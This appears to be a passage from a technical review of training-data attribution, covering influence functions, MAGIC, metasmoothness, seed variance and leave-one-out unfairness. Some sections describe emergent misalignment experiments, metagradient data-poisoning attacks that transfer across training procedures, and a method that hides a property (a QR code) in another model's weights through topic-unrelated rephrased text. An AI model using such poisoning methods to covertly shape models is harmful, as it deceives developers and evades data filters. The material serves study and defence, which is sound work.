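So far, the measurement φ has mostly been the loss on a particular piece of text. A single text may not capture a broad tendency such as flattery, and high scores often go to training examples that merely share words with that text. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead finds a direction v in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, for instance by training a simple classifier on that activity. It then defines φ as the strength of the activity along v and keeps the rest of the influence formula the same.

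The paper also derives faster approximations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix removes the need to invert it, and further simplifications eliminate the gradients. The simplest version, *Vector Filter*, measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. They then removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained. Removing the examples selected by Concept Influence reduced the model's "evil" rating, assigned by another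 language model, more than removing those selected by ordinary influence functions. In their summary, Kowal and colleagues report that training on all the insecure code gave a rating of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave about 10%. The fast approximations did worse when the fine-tuning data differed greatly from the test questions.

These tests show that the scores can identify harmful groups of examples. They don't check whether the scores predict how much the behaviour will change, so they are weaker evidence of smoothness than MAGIC's results. But they are closer to a developer's problem, because they involve deliberately chosen data and a behaviour that matters for safety.

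### Training from scratch and longer runs

Fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that already works. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) instead tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from random starting parameters on web text and arithmetic. For the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step of the backward pass, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸.

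Lee and colleagues then capped the derivative during the backward pass, which made every score finite without changing the trained model. But the scores still failed to predict the effects of removing data. The linear datamodeling scores in two runs were 0.22 and 0.17, which are indistinguishable from chance with only 12 subsets per run.

Predictions over short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took saved copies of the larger model from four stages of learning and trained each for another 100 steps on new data. They scored only the data from those steps and checked the scores by retraining from the saved copy. The median linear datamodeling score was at least 0.86 at every stage and at least 0.99 at three of them. At one of the four stages, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, but its loss on the answers was already responding to the data in a regular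 way.

With the smaller model, scores reached 0.99 for some short stretches but fell to −0.08 when Lee and colleagues extended the stretch to 400 steps. They also used smaller batches for the longer stretches, so the length of training may not be the only cause. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a method related to MAGIC, but requiring less computation, to predict the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step. Their predictions for small image classifiers were also worse when more training remained after that step, and when the step size was larger. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the correlation with the true effects fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when they raised the step size twelvefold.

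A good prediction for one training run may also be useless for another. Lee and colleagues compared scores for the same pieces of data across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisation methods, and found correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. However, the same kinds of data had the most extreme scores across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which uses MAGIC to study how Wikipedia articles shape a model's values, addresses this variation by repeating the calculation with five seeds.

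MAGIC's success with language models is therefore mostly limited to fine-tuning and short stretches of pretraining. The failure over a full run shows that a derivative can exist at every step and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing data. It doesn't prove that full runs are unpredictable, because a different training procedure or a better method might do well.

### Removing related examples

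A developer may want to remove all the examples on one subject, which a random 1% of a dataset rarely contains. Additivity can fail for such examples because they can substitute for one another. Suppose the mistyped point (3,6) appears twice in the data for the line, giving a fitted slope of 1.783. Removing one copy lowers the slope by 0.140, so removing both would lower it by 0.280 if the effects were additive. It actually falls by 0.783, because neither copy is left to keep the slope high. The derivative is even less accurate, predicting a fall of 0.170.

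Gunn shows a similar failure in a tiny language model trained on a list of names. Removing all 18 names that contain the letter "x" should make the model worse at predicting the name "max". The straight-line estimate was inaccurate, but adding the second and third terms of the Taylor series made it much better. Gunn's method estimates these terms by differentiating the training run in random directions. Unlike with MAGIC, researchers can choose the measurement after the main calculation.

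Gunn proves that, with enough computation, this method can predict the effect of a removal to any desired accuracy. The proof requires a condition that Gunn calls *stability*, which limits the size of every term in the Taylor series. This condition is stronger than continuity and differs from stability in learning theory. In the tiny model, with training modified slightly to make it smoother, the terms shrank fast enough to satisfy the condition. Gunn did not measure how the terms change with model or dataset size, which could determine how many examples one can remove before the predictions fail.

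Quirke and colleagues tried targeted removal on a much larger language model, with seven billion parameters, whose developers had filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to that knowledge, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a test of biological knowledge. They then retrained without the 10% of tokens scored as most helpful. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The scores had clearly identified the tokens that mattered, but the researchers did not check whether the scores also predicted the size of the increase.

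## Metasmoothness: measuring and improving the regularity of training

MAGIC's accurate predictions came from training procedures that researchers had adjusted to make smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact derivatives REPLAY computed for standard training were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the training setup. They traced the problem to the training map, whose result depended too irregularly on the setup, and proposed *metasmoothness* as a measure of the map's regularity.

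### Derivatives that blow up

A *metagradient* is a derivative taken through a whole training run. Engstrom and colleagues use it to improve a training setup by *metagradient descent*. They train a model, compute how the measurement φ would respond to each part of the setup, move the setup a small step in the direction that improves φ, and train again. The setup might be the pixels of the training images, the data weights, or the step size at each point in training. They used it to choose training data, where it beat earlier selection methods, and to find competitive step-size schedules. The method works only if the metagradient still describes f after the setup has moved.

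Most developers train language models with *Adam* or a close relative, and a square root in Adam can make the metagradient infinite. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another, q, of their squares. It divides the first by √q to decide how far to move the parameter. The slope of √q is 1/(2√q), which is infinite when q = 0, for example if the parameter's gradient has been zero so far. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore add a small constant inside the square root. They chose 10⁻⁶ for Gemma-2B, which limits the slope to 500, and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2, which limits it to 5,000. Quirke and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ when they reproduced the GPT-2 result, and they describe the setting as sensitive.

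A finite metagradient can also be misleading, as it was in the full pretraining run where Lee and colleagues capped it. But a bad prediction doesn't prove that training is irregular, because the researcher may have differentiated the wrong procedure. Deng and colleagues point out that many attribution methods assume plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When they corrected the formula for GPT-2 and left training unchanged, the correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73. To separate irregular training from errors in the calculation, Engstrom and colleagues defined metasmoothness without using metagradients.

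### Two definitions

Let z describe the training setup, v a direction in which to change it, and h a small step. The metasmoothness of f at z in the direction v is

S = |f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h².

This is a second finite difference. It compares the change in f over the first step with the change over the second, and it is zero if the two are equal. Despite the name, a larger S means a less smooth function.

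For the line with the mistyped point (3,6), the fitted slope goes from 1 to 1.153 to 1.265 as the point's weight goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2. The slope rises by 0.153 and then by 0.112, so S is about 4.0. As the weight goes from 0.8 to 0.9 to 1, the slope rises by 0.028 and then by 0.025, and S is only about 0.36. If v has length 1, S cannot exceed the smoothness constant β, which is 6.48 for this line.

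S depends on the units of the measurement, which makes it hard to compare different networks. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also define *empirical metasmoothness*, which uses all the model's parameters and always lies between −1 and 1:

1. Train three models with the same seed, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv.
2. For each parameter, check whether it moves in the same direction from the second run to the third as from the first to the second. Score it +1 if it does and −1 if it reverses.
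3. Average these scores, weighting each parameter by the distance between its values in the first and third runs.

Here is the calculation for a model with three parameters. The numbers are invented.

| Parameter | First run | Second run | Third run | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | +1 | 0.10 |
| b | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −1 | 0.02 |
| c | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.08 | +1 | 0.08 |

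The weights add up to 0.20, so the empirical metasmoothness is (0.10 − 0.02 + 0.08)/0.20 = 0.8.

Parameter b counts for little because it partly returned to where it began. If it had returned all the way, its weight would be zero and the model would score a perfect 1. This weighting makes unrelated runs score near 0, which is useful even though ignoring a full reversal looks like a flaw. Suppose training is so erratic that a parameter takes the values 1, 2 and 4 across the three runs in random order. It counts positively only if the second run gets the middle value, and its weight is then 4 − 1 = 3. If the second run gets 1, the parameter counts negatively with weight 2, and if it gets 4, negatively with weight 1. These cases are equally likely, so their contributions average to exactly zero. The same holds for any three values.

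The use of signs is a more serious limitation. Parameter c moves three times as far in the second step as in the first, yet it counts as full agreement. So even a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that a straight-line prediction is accurate.

### Design choices that raise the score

Engstrom and colleagues measured the metasmoothness of many versions of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The setup z was a change to the pixels of 1,000 randomly chosen training images, with z = 0 for the originals, and v was a random direction. The standard versions were not metasmooth, but several changes to the network increased metasmoothness.

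Making the network wider raised the score, and batch size also mattered. Placing *batch normalisation* before the activation function (such as ReLU) instead of after it also raised the score. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values across the minibatch to a standard average and spread. Scaling down the network's final outputs helped as well. Engstrom and colleagues found these changes by trying combinations from a list of options, so their results show which ones worked for this network but not why.

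Another change smooths *max pooling*, which many image networks use to keep only the largest of a few neighbouring values. If the values are 1.0 and 1.1, the whole gradient goes to the second. A small change in the data that pushes the first above the second switches the whole gradient to the first. A smooth substitute for the maximum of a and b is 0.1·ln(e^(10a) + e^(10b)), which splits the gradient 27% to 73% here and shifts the shares gradually as the values change. The classifier that Ilyas and Engstrom used to test MAGIC had smooth pooling of this general kind and multiplied its final outputs by 0.04.

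Engstrom and colleagues saw no clear relation between metasmoothness and accuracy across the versions they trained. The most metasmooth versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, which were not always metasmooth themselves. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one small network on an easy task.

Language models may be harder to stabilise without losing ability. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of stabilising the full training run of their 86-million-parameter model, which normally solved 189 of 200 arithmetic problems. It solved 193 when they capped the gradients during training and 194 when they switched to a different optimiser, Muon, but none when they damped the optimiser's updates more strongly. They found that damping could not preserve both the model's ability and a stable derivative through the full run.

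Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to alter training images so that the retrained network would have a higher loss on held-out images, and this worked better for the versions with higher scores. The score comes from a random direction, while the alterations follow a carefully chosen one, so the score might not have predicted how well the alterations worked. The result is therefore good evidence that the score measures how well metagradients can steer training. This test was an attack, but a developer could use the same method to lower the loss.

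### Starting from a partly trained model

Finding a smooth version of a training procedure can take a lot of work. As a shortcut, Ilyas and Engstrom train the model in the ordinary way for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. They found that this was enough to make the rest of training smooth.

Experiments on the early phase of training suggest why it works. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that changing a single weight early in training can make two otherwise identical runs diverge, while a change of the same size later may not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes an early chaotic phase followed by a calmer one. Both papers disturb the parameters instead of the data, but changing a training example also disturbs the parameters, so its effect should grow in the same way. Starting after the chaotic phase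 avoids much of this growth.

The shortcut leaves out the effect of the earliest data, because that data is now part of a fixed starting point. Lee and colleagues showed how much an earlier phase can matter, although theirs was a full pretraining phase rather than a few hundred steps. They pretrained one small model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of training that included arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 problems, while the one pretrained on web text solved only 26. MAGIC's predictions within the arithmetic phase were almost perfect for both models, with scores of 0.995 and 0.996, but they could not capture the effect of choosing code or web text, which made the larger difference. If a safety problem began in the excluded data, an analysis of the smooth phase would miss its cause.

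Later training can also be unstable. If a loss has curvature c near its minimum, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. When ηc = 1.9, the distance shrinks by 10% at each step, and when ηc = 2.1, it grows by 10%. Training that stays near the boundary, ηc = 2, is at the *edge of stability*. The same factor applies to the distance between two runs that differ slightly, so training past this edge amplifies small differences.

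*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) finds that language models often train near the edge of stability. At many points in the pretraining of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, a local simulation of training stayed bounded at step sizes below roughly the one in use and diverged at larger ones. This behaviour depended on the step-size schedule and the batch size, and it disappeared at the smallest batch size and at extreme step sizes.

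Engstrom and colleagues left open how metasmoothness relates to such phenomena. If the two are closely connected, developers could make training smoother through settings they already control. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate at larger step sizes, which fits this idea. For one small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.79 at the smallest step size and 0.09 at a step size a hundred times larger. However, smaller steps also slow training, and the higher correlation may only reflect how little the classifier had changed from its starting point.

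### What a high score leaves out

Empirical metasmoothness is a limited target for a developer who wants safer models, partly because the score describes a single direction from a single starting setup. The 1,000 images in the ResNet-9 study have 3,072,000 pixel values in total. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, and typically only about 1/1,750 of its length lies along that one. A high score for random changes to the pixels is therefore weak evidence about the few changes an attacker would look for. The developer could instead choose v to represent a change of interest, such as giving more weight to documents about dangerous chemistry, but each new direction needs two more training runs.

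The score is also computed from parameters, not from the behaviour that matters for safety. It gives more weight to parameters that move further, but the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect, as the single crucial weight in Mistral-7B illustrates. For safety, the first definition is more suitable, with φ as the probability of a harmful answer. It lacks the scale from −1 to 1, but the developer can specify how large a departure from a straight line would matter.

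The size of h matters for both definitions. Suppose f(z) = z + 0.001·sin(10,000z), a straight line with tiny ripples. With h = 0.1, runs at z = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give about 0, 0.101 and 0.201, so the function looks almost straight and S is only 0.07. But the slope at z = 0 is 11, so a metagradient there would overstate the effect of changing z by 0.1 about elevenfold. The three runs are a good guide to changes of roughly size h, but they can miss the smaller-scale irregularity that affects a metagradient.

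Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because the model produces much of its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that the record of one such training run is not generally enough to recover the total effect of changing an example. Metasmoothness could include the effect on later data if each of the three runs generated its own data. But a language model generates text one token at a time, and even with the seed fixed, a slight change in its probabilities can change which token it picks, and so the text that follows. A small change to the training data may therefore change the trained model abruptly, even if every update to the parameters is smooth.

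Later work has mostly not used the three-run score to settle these questions. Chen and colleagues assume that training is smooth and deterministic, and Lee and colleagues test predictions directly by retraining. Direct tests need many more runs (48 for each of the main stretches of training that Lee and colleagues studied), but they check whether the forecast is right, which is what a developer wants to know. Because the score needs only three runs, it makes more sense as a way to choose between training procedures before running direct tests.

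### Smooth but sensitive training

Multiplying every parameter change by 1,000 leaves empirical metasmoothness the same, so the score doesn't measure sensitivity. A procedure that returns 1000z, the earlier example of a sensitive but predictable function, scores 1. A procedure that returns 0.001·sin(100z) never moves more than 0.001 from zero, but it scores −1, the lowest possible score, with runs at z = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 because its parameter goes down and then up. If the parameter were a model's rate of harmful answers, the second procedure would be much safer, even though it is harder to extrapolate.

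A real training run can also respond predictably to small changes in its data and still depend strongly on particular data. One of the short stretches of training that Lee and colleagues tested began when their 152-million-parameter model was just starting to solve arithmetic problems. Removing a random 1% of the data in that stretch typically changed the loss by about 0.2%, and MAGIC predicted these changes well. They then trained from the same starting point for eight passes over a dataset with one eighth of its blocks removed. The model went on to solve an average of 148 of 200 problems when they removed blocks at random, but none when all the removed blocks were worked examples. It solved between 126 and 144 when they instead removed any one of the other three kinds of arithmetic text. The worked examples shared the format of the test, which probably accounts for part of the effect, and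 removing them is a far larger change than removing a random 1%. But a developer who had seen only the small, predictable effects might not have expected the model to lose the skill.

When training is smooth, an attacker can use metagradients to find which changes to the data do the most damage. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradient descent to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%, to make the retrained classifier as inaccurate as possible. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack reduced it only to 91%. The attack assumes detailed knowledge of the victim's data and training procedure, which outsiders often lack.

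Keeping training irregular gives developers little protection against attacks on their training data, and it makes their own forecasts worse. Engstrom and colleagues added the images they had optimised against the smooth procedure to the training data of a standard, less smooth one, and accuracy still fell from about 93% to 83%. An attacker can therefore optimise the data on a smooth copy of the victim's procedure and keep most of the effect.

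Altered data can also give a model a specific property rather than damaging it generally. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses metagradients to reward a language model for writing text that changes another model in a chosen way. In one experiment, the first model rephrased Wikipedia articles, and ordinary further training on the rephrased articles left the image of a QR code in the weights of the second model's final layer. The articles' subject matter was unrelated to the QR code, so a filter based on subject matter would not have caught them. According to the paper, the method can produce both desirable and undesirable properties.

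Only a limit on sensitivity would restrict such attacks in every direction. In the CIFAR-10 attack, 1,000 images lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, so any valid bound for that procedure must allow at least 0.014 points per image. To guarantee that 1,000 altered images lower accuracy by no more than one point, a developer would need a bound of 0.001 points per image, one-fourteenth as large. Making the procedure smoother would not by itself reduce its sensitivity.

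## Separating the effect of data from the randomness of training

The three runs behind a metasmoothness score use the same seed, and MAGIC's predictions are tested on models retrained with the same seed. If a developer changes the data and retrains with a new seed, a difference in the resulting model is only weak evidence that the data mattered. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and varied only the random choices. The models were all about 90% accurate, but any two of them disagreed, on average, on 10.7% of the test images. So if a developer removes some examples, retrains with a new seed and finds that 11% of the answers have changed, the removal may have had almost no effect.

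To detect an effect, the developer has to train several models on each dataset and check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Small data changes require many runs. In the experiment above, the test loss had a standard deviation of 0.0072 between runs. If removing one example changed the average loss by 0.001, it would take about 415 runs on each dataset before the difference was twice its standard error. This noise also complicates tests of influence functions, which often fail to predict the result of retraining without one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that a low correlation between predicted and actual results may reflect noise in the retrained models instead of a fault in the method.

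### Two parts of the prediction error

If the seed is random, the output f(w) is random too. Let f̂(w) be a forecast made from the data weights alone. Ilyas and Engstrom split its average squared error over seeds into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)].

The first part is *reducible*, because a better forecast of the average output would remove it. The second is the variance between seeds, which is the same for every forecast. For example, suppose that after a data change, half the seeds give a model with a 10% rate of harmful answers and the other half give one with a 50% rate. The best forecast is the average, 30%, which has no reducible error but is still wrong by 20 percentage points for every model.

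Fixing the seed makes the second part zero. This is appropriate for a question about one particular model, such as whether it would still have revealed a private record if its developer had left out a certain document. It is not enough when a developer wants to know whether a dataset tends to produce safe models, because the result for one seed may be an accident of that seed. Averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds would answer that question.

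Reusing the same seed doesn't remove all the randomness from training, because the software libraries that run networks on graphics processors often allow tiny variations in their arithmetic to run faster. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, these variations changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. The developer has to turn them off separately, which slows training by about 15%.

Removing an example can also disturb the random choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) describes language-model training in which the software shuffles the documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences. Deleting a document before this step can shift the boundaries of all later sequences, so the two runs differ in much more than one document. Setting the document's data weight to zero after packing avoids this.

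### One bit in one weight

To find out which random choices matter most, Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time over 100 runs and held the others fixed. They also tried the smallest change that 32-bit numbers allow, moving one randomly chosen starting weight to the next available value, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What varied between runs | Average disagreement between two models |
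|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 10.6% |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 10.5% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% |
| All sources of randomness | 10.7% |

Changing a single bit of one weight produced almost as much disagreement as using completely new starting parameters. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both models ended near 90% accuracy, but their final losses differed by about 18 million times the change in the weight. In a small recurrent language model, disagreement was similarly 17.7% after one-bit changes and 17.4% when all the randomness varied.

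In linear models, whose loss is convex, one-bit changes changed no test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back. These results fit the stability bounds, which are much stronger for convex losses.

The result also means that fixing the seed may not isolate the effect of a training example. Removing the example slightly changes the parameters at the first step that would have used it, and when training is this unstable, any slight change can cause the same divergence. Fixing the seed eliminates the variance between seeds, but f may still be so irregular that comparing two models reveals little about the removed example. A fixed seed is therefore most informative when training is also smooth, as it was in MAGIC's successful tests.

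### Disturbing training early and late

The experiments in *The Butterfly Effect* measure how this sensitivity changes during training. The researchers trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly disturbed the copy's parameters. They then finished training both networks with identical data and random choices, and compared the results in four ways:

- The *distance* between the two lists of parameters.
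- The *loss barrier*, which is the largest rise in training loss along the straight line from one network's parameters to the other's, relative to the losses at the two ends.
- The barrier after *permutation alignment*, which reorders the neurons of one network to match the other's as closely as possible.
- The similarity of the *activations* in a late layer when both networks process the same inputs, expressed as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees.

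Two models can behave the same even when there is a barrier between them. The earlier model that outputs θ² has two equivalent minima when the target is 1, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 between them. Permutation alignment checks for a similar problem in networks, where two models may differ only in the order of their neurons.

For a 20-layer image classifier, disturbing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. Alignment did not lower the barriers, and higher barriers went with less similar activations. The runs had therefore probably learned different functions, although a better alignment method might still find a match. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a disturbance about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights to produce a barrier. Using a wider, shallower network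 and increasing the step size more slowly at first both reduced the instability at the start, but even together they did not remove it.

Summers and Dinneen found a much slower decline. They kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the random choices vary, and the final accuracies still varied almost as much as usual. One reason may be that their runs received new randomness at every later step, while those in *The Butterfly Effect* were disturbed only once. The two experiments also measured different things. Networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual inputs, so the absence of a barrier doesn't show that one network's safety test results apply to the other.

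Fine-tuning usually starts after the most sensitive phase, and pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones. But longer pretraining did not always help. *The Butterfly Effect* tests BERT models fine-tuned from copies saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the language tasks, the models with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. OLMo, a larger language model, also became less stable in some cases when the researchers fine-tuned it on mathematics problems after longer pretraining. They suggest that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they haven't tested this explanation. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between parameters had little or no relation to the barrier.

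### Language models trained with several seeds

Few developers pretrain the same language model more than once, because each run takes a lot of computation. Van der Wal and colleagues extended the Pythia family of models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run at a given size used a different random seed, which changed the starting parameters and which examples were grouped into each minibatch.

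Average scores varied little between seeds, but individual answers varied a lot. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 until the end of training at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

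Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss and unusually poor final scores. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, so someone who trained that model only once would have had a one-in-five chance of drawing conclusions from an outlier. Parameter statistics began to look abnormal long before the scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final performance reliably.

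These models are small. Van der Wal and colleagues also list 25 versions of BERT, a set of GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters, and ten Llama models with seven billion parameters each, whose intermediate copies are not public. There is therefore much less evidence about seed variation in models as large as those companies now deploy.

### Luck on the test set

Two models can have different test scores without one being better than the other. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The best quarter of models on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the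 second half, so their higher scores on the first half were almost entirely due to chance.

The models' errors on different images were nearly independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the models and another by 60.7%. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the models would get both right, and the true figure was 21.83%. A test score therefore behaves like the average of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias. If εᵢ is the share of models that get image i wrong, and n is the number of images, independent errors would give the test error a variance of

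(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Only the excess over the prediction reflects real differences in quality. Jordan estimated from this excess that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points between seeds.

The seed mattered more in some other cases. When Jordan stopped training after 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points. For fine-tuned copies of BERT, it was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. The standard deviation was also larger on unfamiliar inputs. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, it was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. A developer can therefore expect well-trained models with different seeds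 to be about equally good on ordinary inputs, but not necessarily on the unusual inputs that many safety tests use.

### Decisions about individuals

Equal accuracy does little to help a person whose outcome depends on the seed. If Jordan's first image were a loan application, only 36% of the equally good models would decide it correctly. Models show *predictive multiplicity* when they are about equally accurate but give conflicting answers. One way to measure this is to count the people who would get a different decision from at least one such model.

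A person's outcome can also depend on whether a stranger's record is in the training data. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, define the unfairness experienced by a person x as

max over i, k of |Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_{S without i}(x) = k]|.

Here h_S is the model trained on the dataset S, k is a possible decision, i is the record left out, and the probabilities are over seeds. The definition takes the worst case over records because an average could hide a few people with very unstable outcomes. It also counts changes in the decision, whether or not the decision is correct, because it is meant to detect arbitrary treatment.

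Black and Fredrikson tested networks on five datasets, including credit records, census data and photographs of faces. For each dataset they trained a baseline model and 100 others (50 for the faces), each with one randomly chosen record left out. They kept the starting parameters and other controllable random choices fixed. The share of cases that received a different prediction from at least one of these models was about 7% for the credit records, 10% for the census data and 77% for the faces, which was the highest of the five. The lowest was about 4%. The pairing of faces during training was still random, which may have inflated the figure for faces, although a check with fixed pairs gave similar results.

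In one case, removing the census record of a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree. The original model had predicted, with 87% confidence, that she earned more than $50,000, and the new one predicted the opposite. Linear models were much more stable on most of the datasets, and nearly all of their predictions that changed had low confidence to begin with. On the census data, the linear model was about as accurate as the network.

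When Black and Fredrikson changed the random seed instead of the data, a similar share of predictions changed. The seed's effect was larger for the credit records and smaller for the census data. Removing a record may therefore act partly as another random disturbance, like changing a single bit, so we can't conclude that the man's record contained important information about the woman.

Black and Fredrikson's definition of leave-one-out unfairness can separate the effect of data from the randomness of training, which an experiment with one fixed seed can't do. Suppose a bank's procedure approves an applicant for 60% of seeds, with or without a certain stranger's record. The stranger then has no effect on the applicant's chances, and if no other record does either, the leave-one-out unfairness is zero. But if removing the record disturbs training as much as a new seed would, the decision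 in a fixed-seed experiment has a 48% chance of changing (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Even when the unfairness is zero, the decision depends on the seed, so the bank can't explain a refusal by anything in the application. Black and Fredrikson note that European data-protection law requires lenders to give meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

Randomness also causes some of the churn, or changes in individual predictions, when a developer retrains a model. Jordan describes earlier research showing that two independently trained classifiers disagree about as often as each is wrong. By this rule, replacing a model that is 90% accurate would change about 10% of its answers even if the data stayed the same, close to the 10.7% that Summers and Dinneen measured. The rule is rough, since in their ImageNet experiment the models were wrong 28% of the time but disagreed only 21% of the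 time. A developer who wants to know how much churn new data has caused should compare the churn after retraining on the new data with the churn after retraining on the old data.

### Predicting a distribution of models

One response, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues call *distributional data attribution*, is to predict how changing the data affects the whole distribution of models over seeds. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without it. A researcher can compare the mean of φ, its variance, or the whole distribution.

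A change in the data can have important effects that don't show up in the mean over seeds. Suppose every seed gives a model that answers 1% of harmful requests. After a data change, 1% of seeds give a model that answers all of them, and the rest give a model that answers none. The mean is still 1%, but the developer now has a one-in-a-hundred chance of training a much more dangerous model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression problem, where removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between seeds.

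To predict such changes, they train models with several seeds and calculate how removing the example would change each run's result. Shifting every result by the predicted amount gives an estimate of the new distribution. For a small network that predicts properties of concrete, the estimates were closer to the results of actual retraining than the original models were. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the method found examples whose removal reduced the variance between seeds, as retraining confirmed.

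This approach can miss runs that switch from one solution to another. In the earlier loss with two minima, raising b from −0.01 to 0.01 moves each minimum to the right by 0.01. It also moves 1% of the runs from the left-hand minimum to the right-hand one, a distance of about 2, which adds 0.02 to the average, for a total change of 0.03. Derivatives from runs that have settled into a minimum predict only 0.01, unless one of the sampled runs started very close to the top of the hill between the minima.

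### Getting the same model from new data

*Replicability* is a condition on the training procedure itself. Suppose S and S′ are two datasets drawn independently from the same source, and r is a seed. A procedure A is ρ-replicable if, for every source,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, two laboratories that each collected their own data from the same source and shared a seed would get exactly the same model at least 95% of the time. This requirement is much stronger than stability under a change to one example, because the two datasets may have no examples in common.

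Randomised rounding shows how a shared seed makes this possible. Suppose two laboratories estimate an average and their results differ by 0.01. They use the shared seed to place the same grid, with a spacing of 0.2, at a random position, and each rounds its result to the nearest grid point. The rounded values differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the two results, and the probability of that is 0.01/0.2, or 5%. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.1. With a fixed grid, the true average might lie right at a boundary, and the laboratories would then often disagree however much data they collected. Rounding made gradient descent unstable in the same way in Shin and Park's example.

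Ordinary neural network training is far from replicable. Summers and Dinneen trained networks on the same data in the same order, from initial parameters that differed by one bit, and the networks still gave different answers on a tenth of the test examples. Rounding the final parameters wouldn't fix this, because the networks' parameters end up too far apart. Replicability also doesn't protect against changes in the source of the data, such as someone starting to poison it.

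Replicability is the better goal for a developer who ships a single model, because users get that model, not the average over seeds. If retraining on fresh data from the same source returned the identical model, every safety test and explanation would remain valid. Distributional attribution is more useful before training, when it can show which data would make a bad outcome less likely across seeds. It can't show whether the shipped model is one of the bad ones, so that model still needs its own tests.

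## Small changes in data that produce large changes in behaviour

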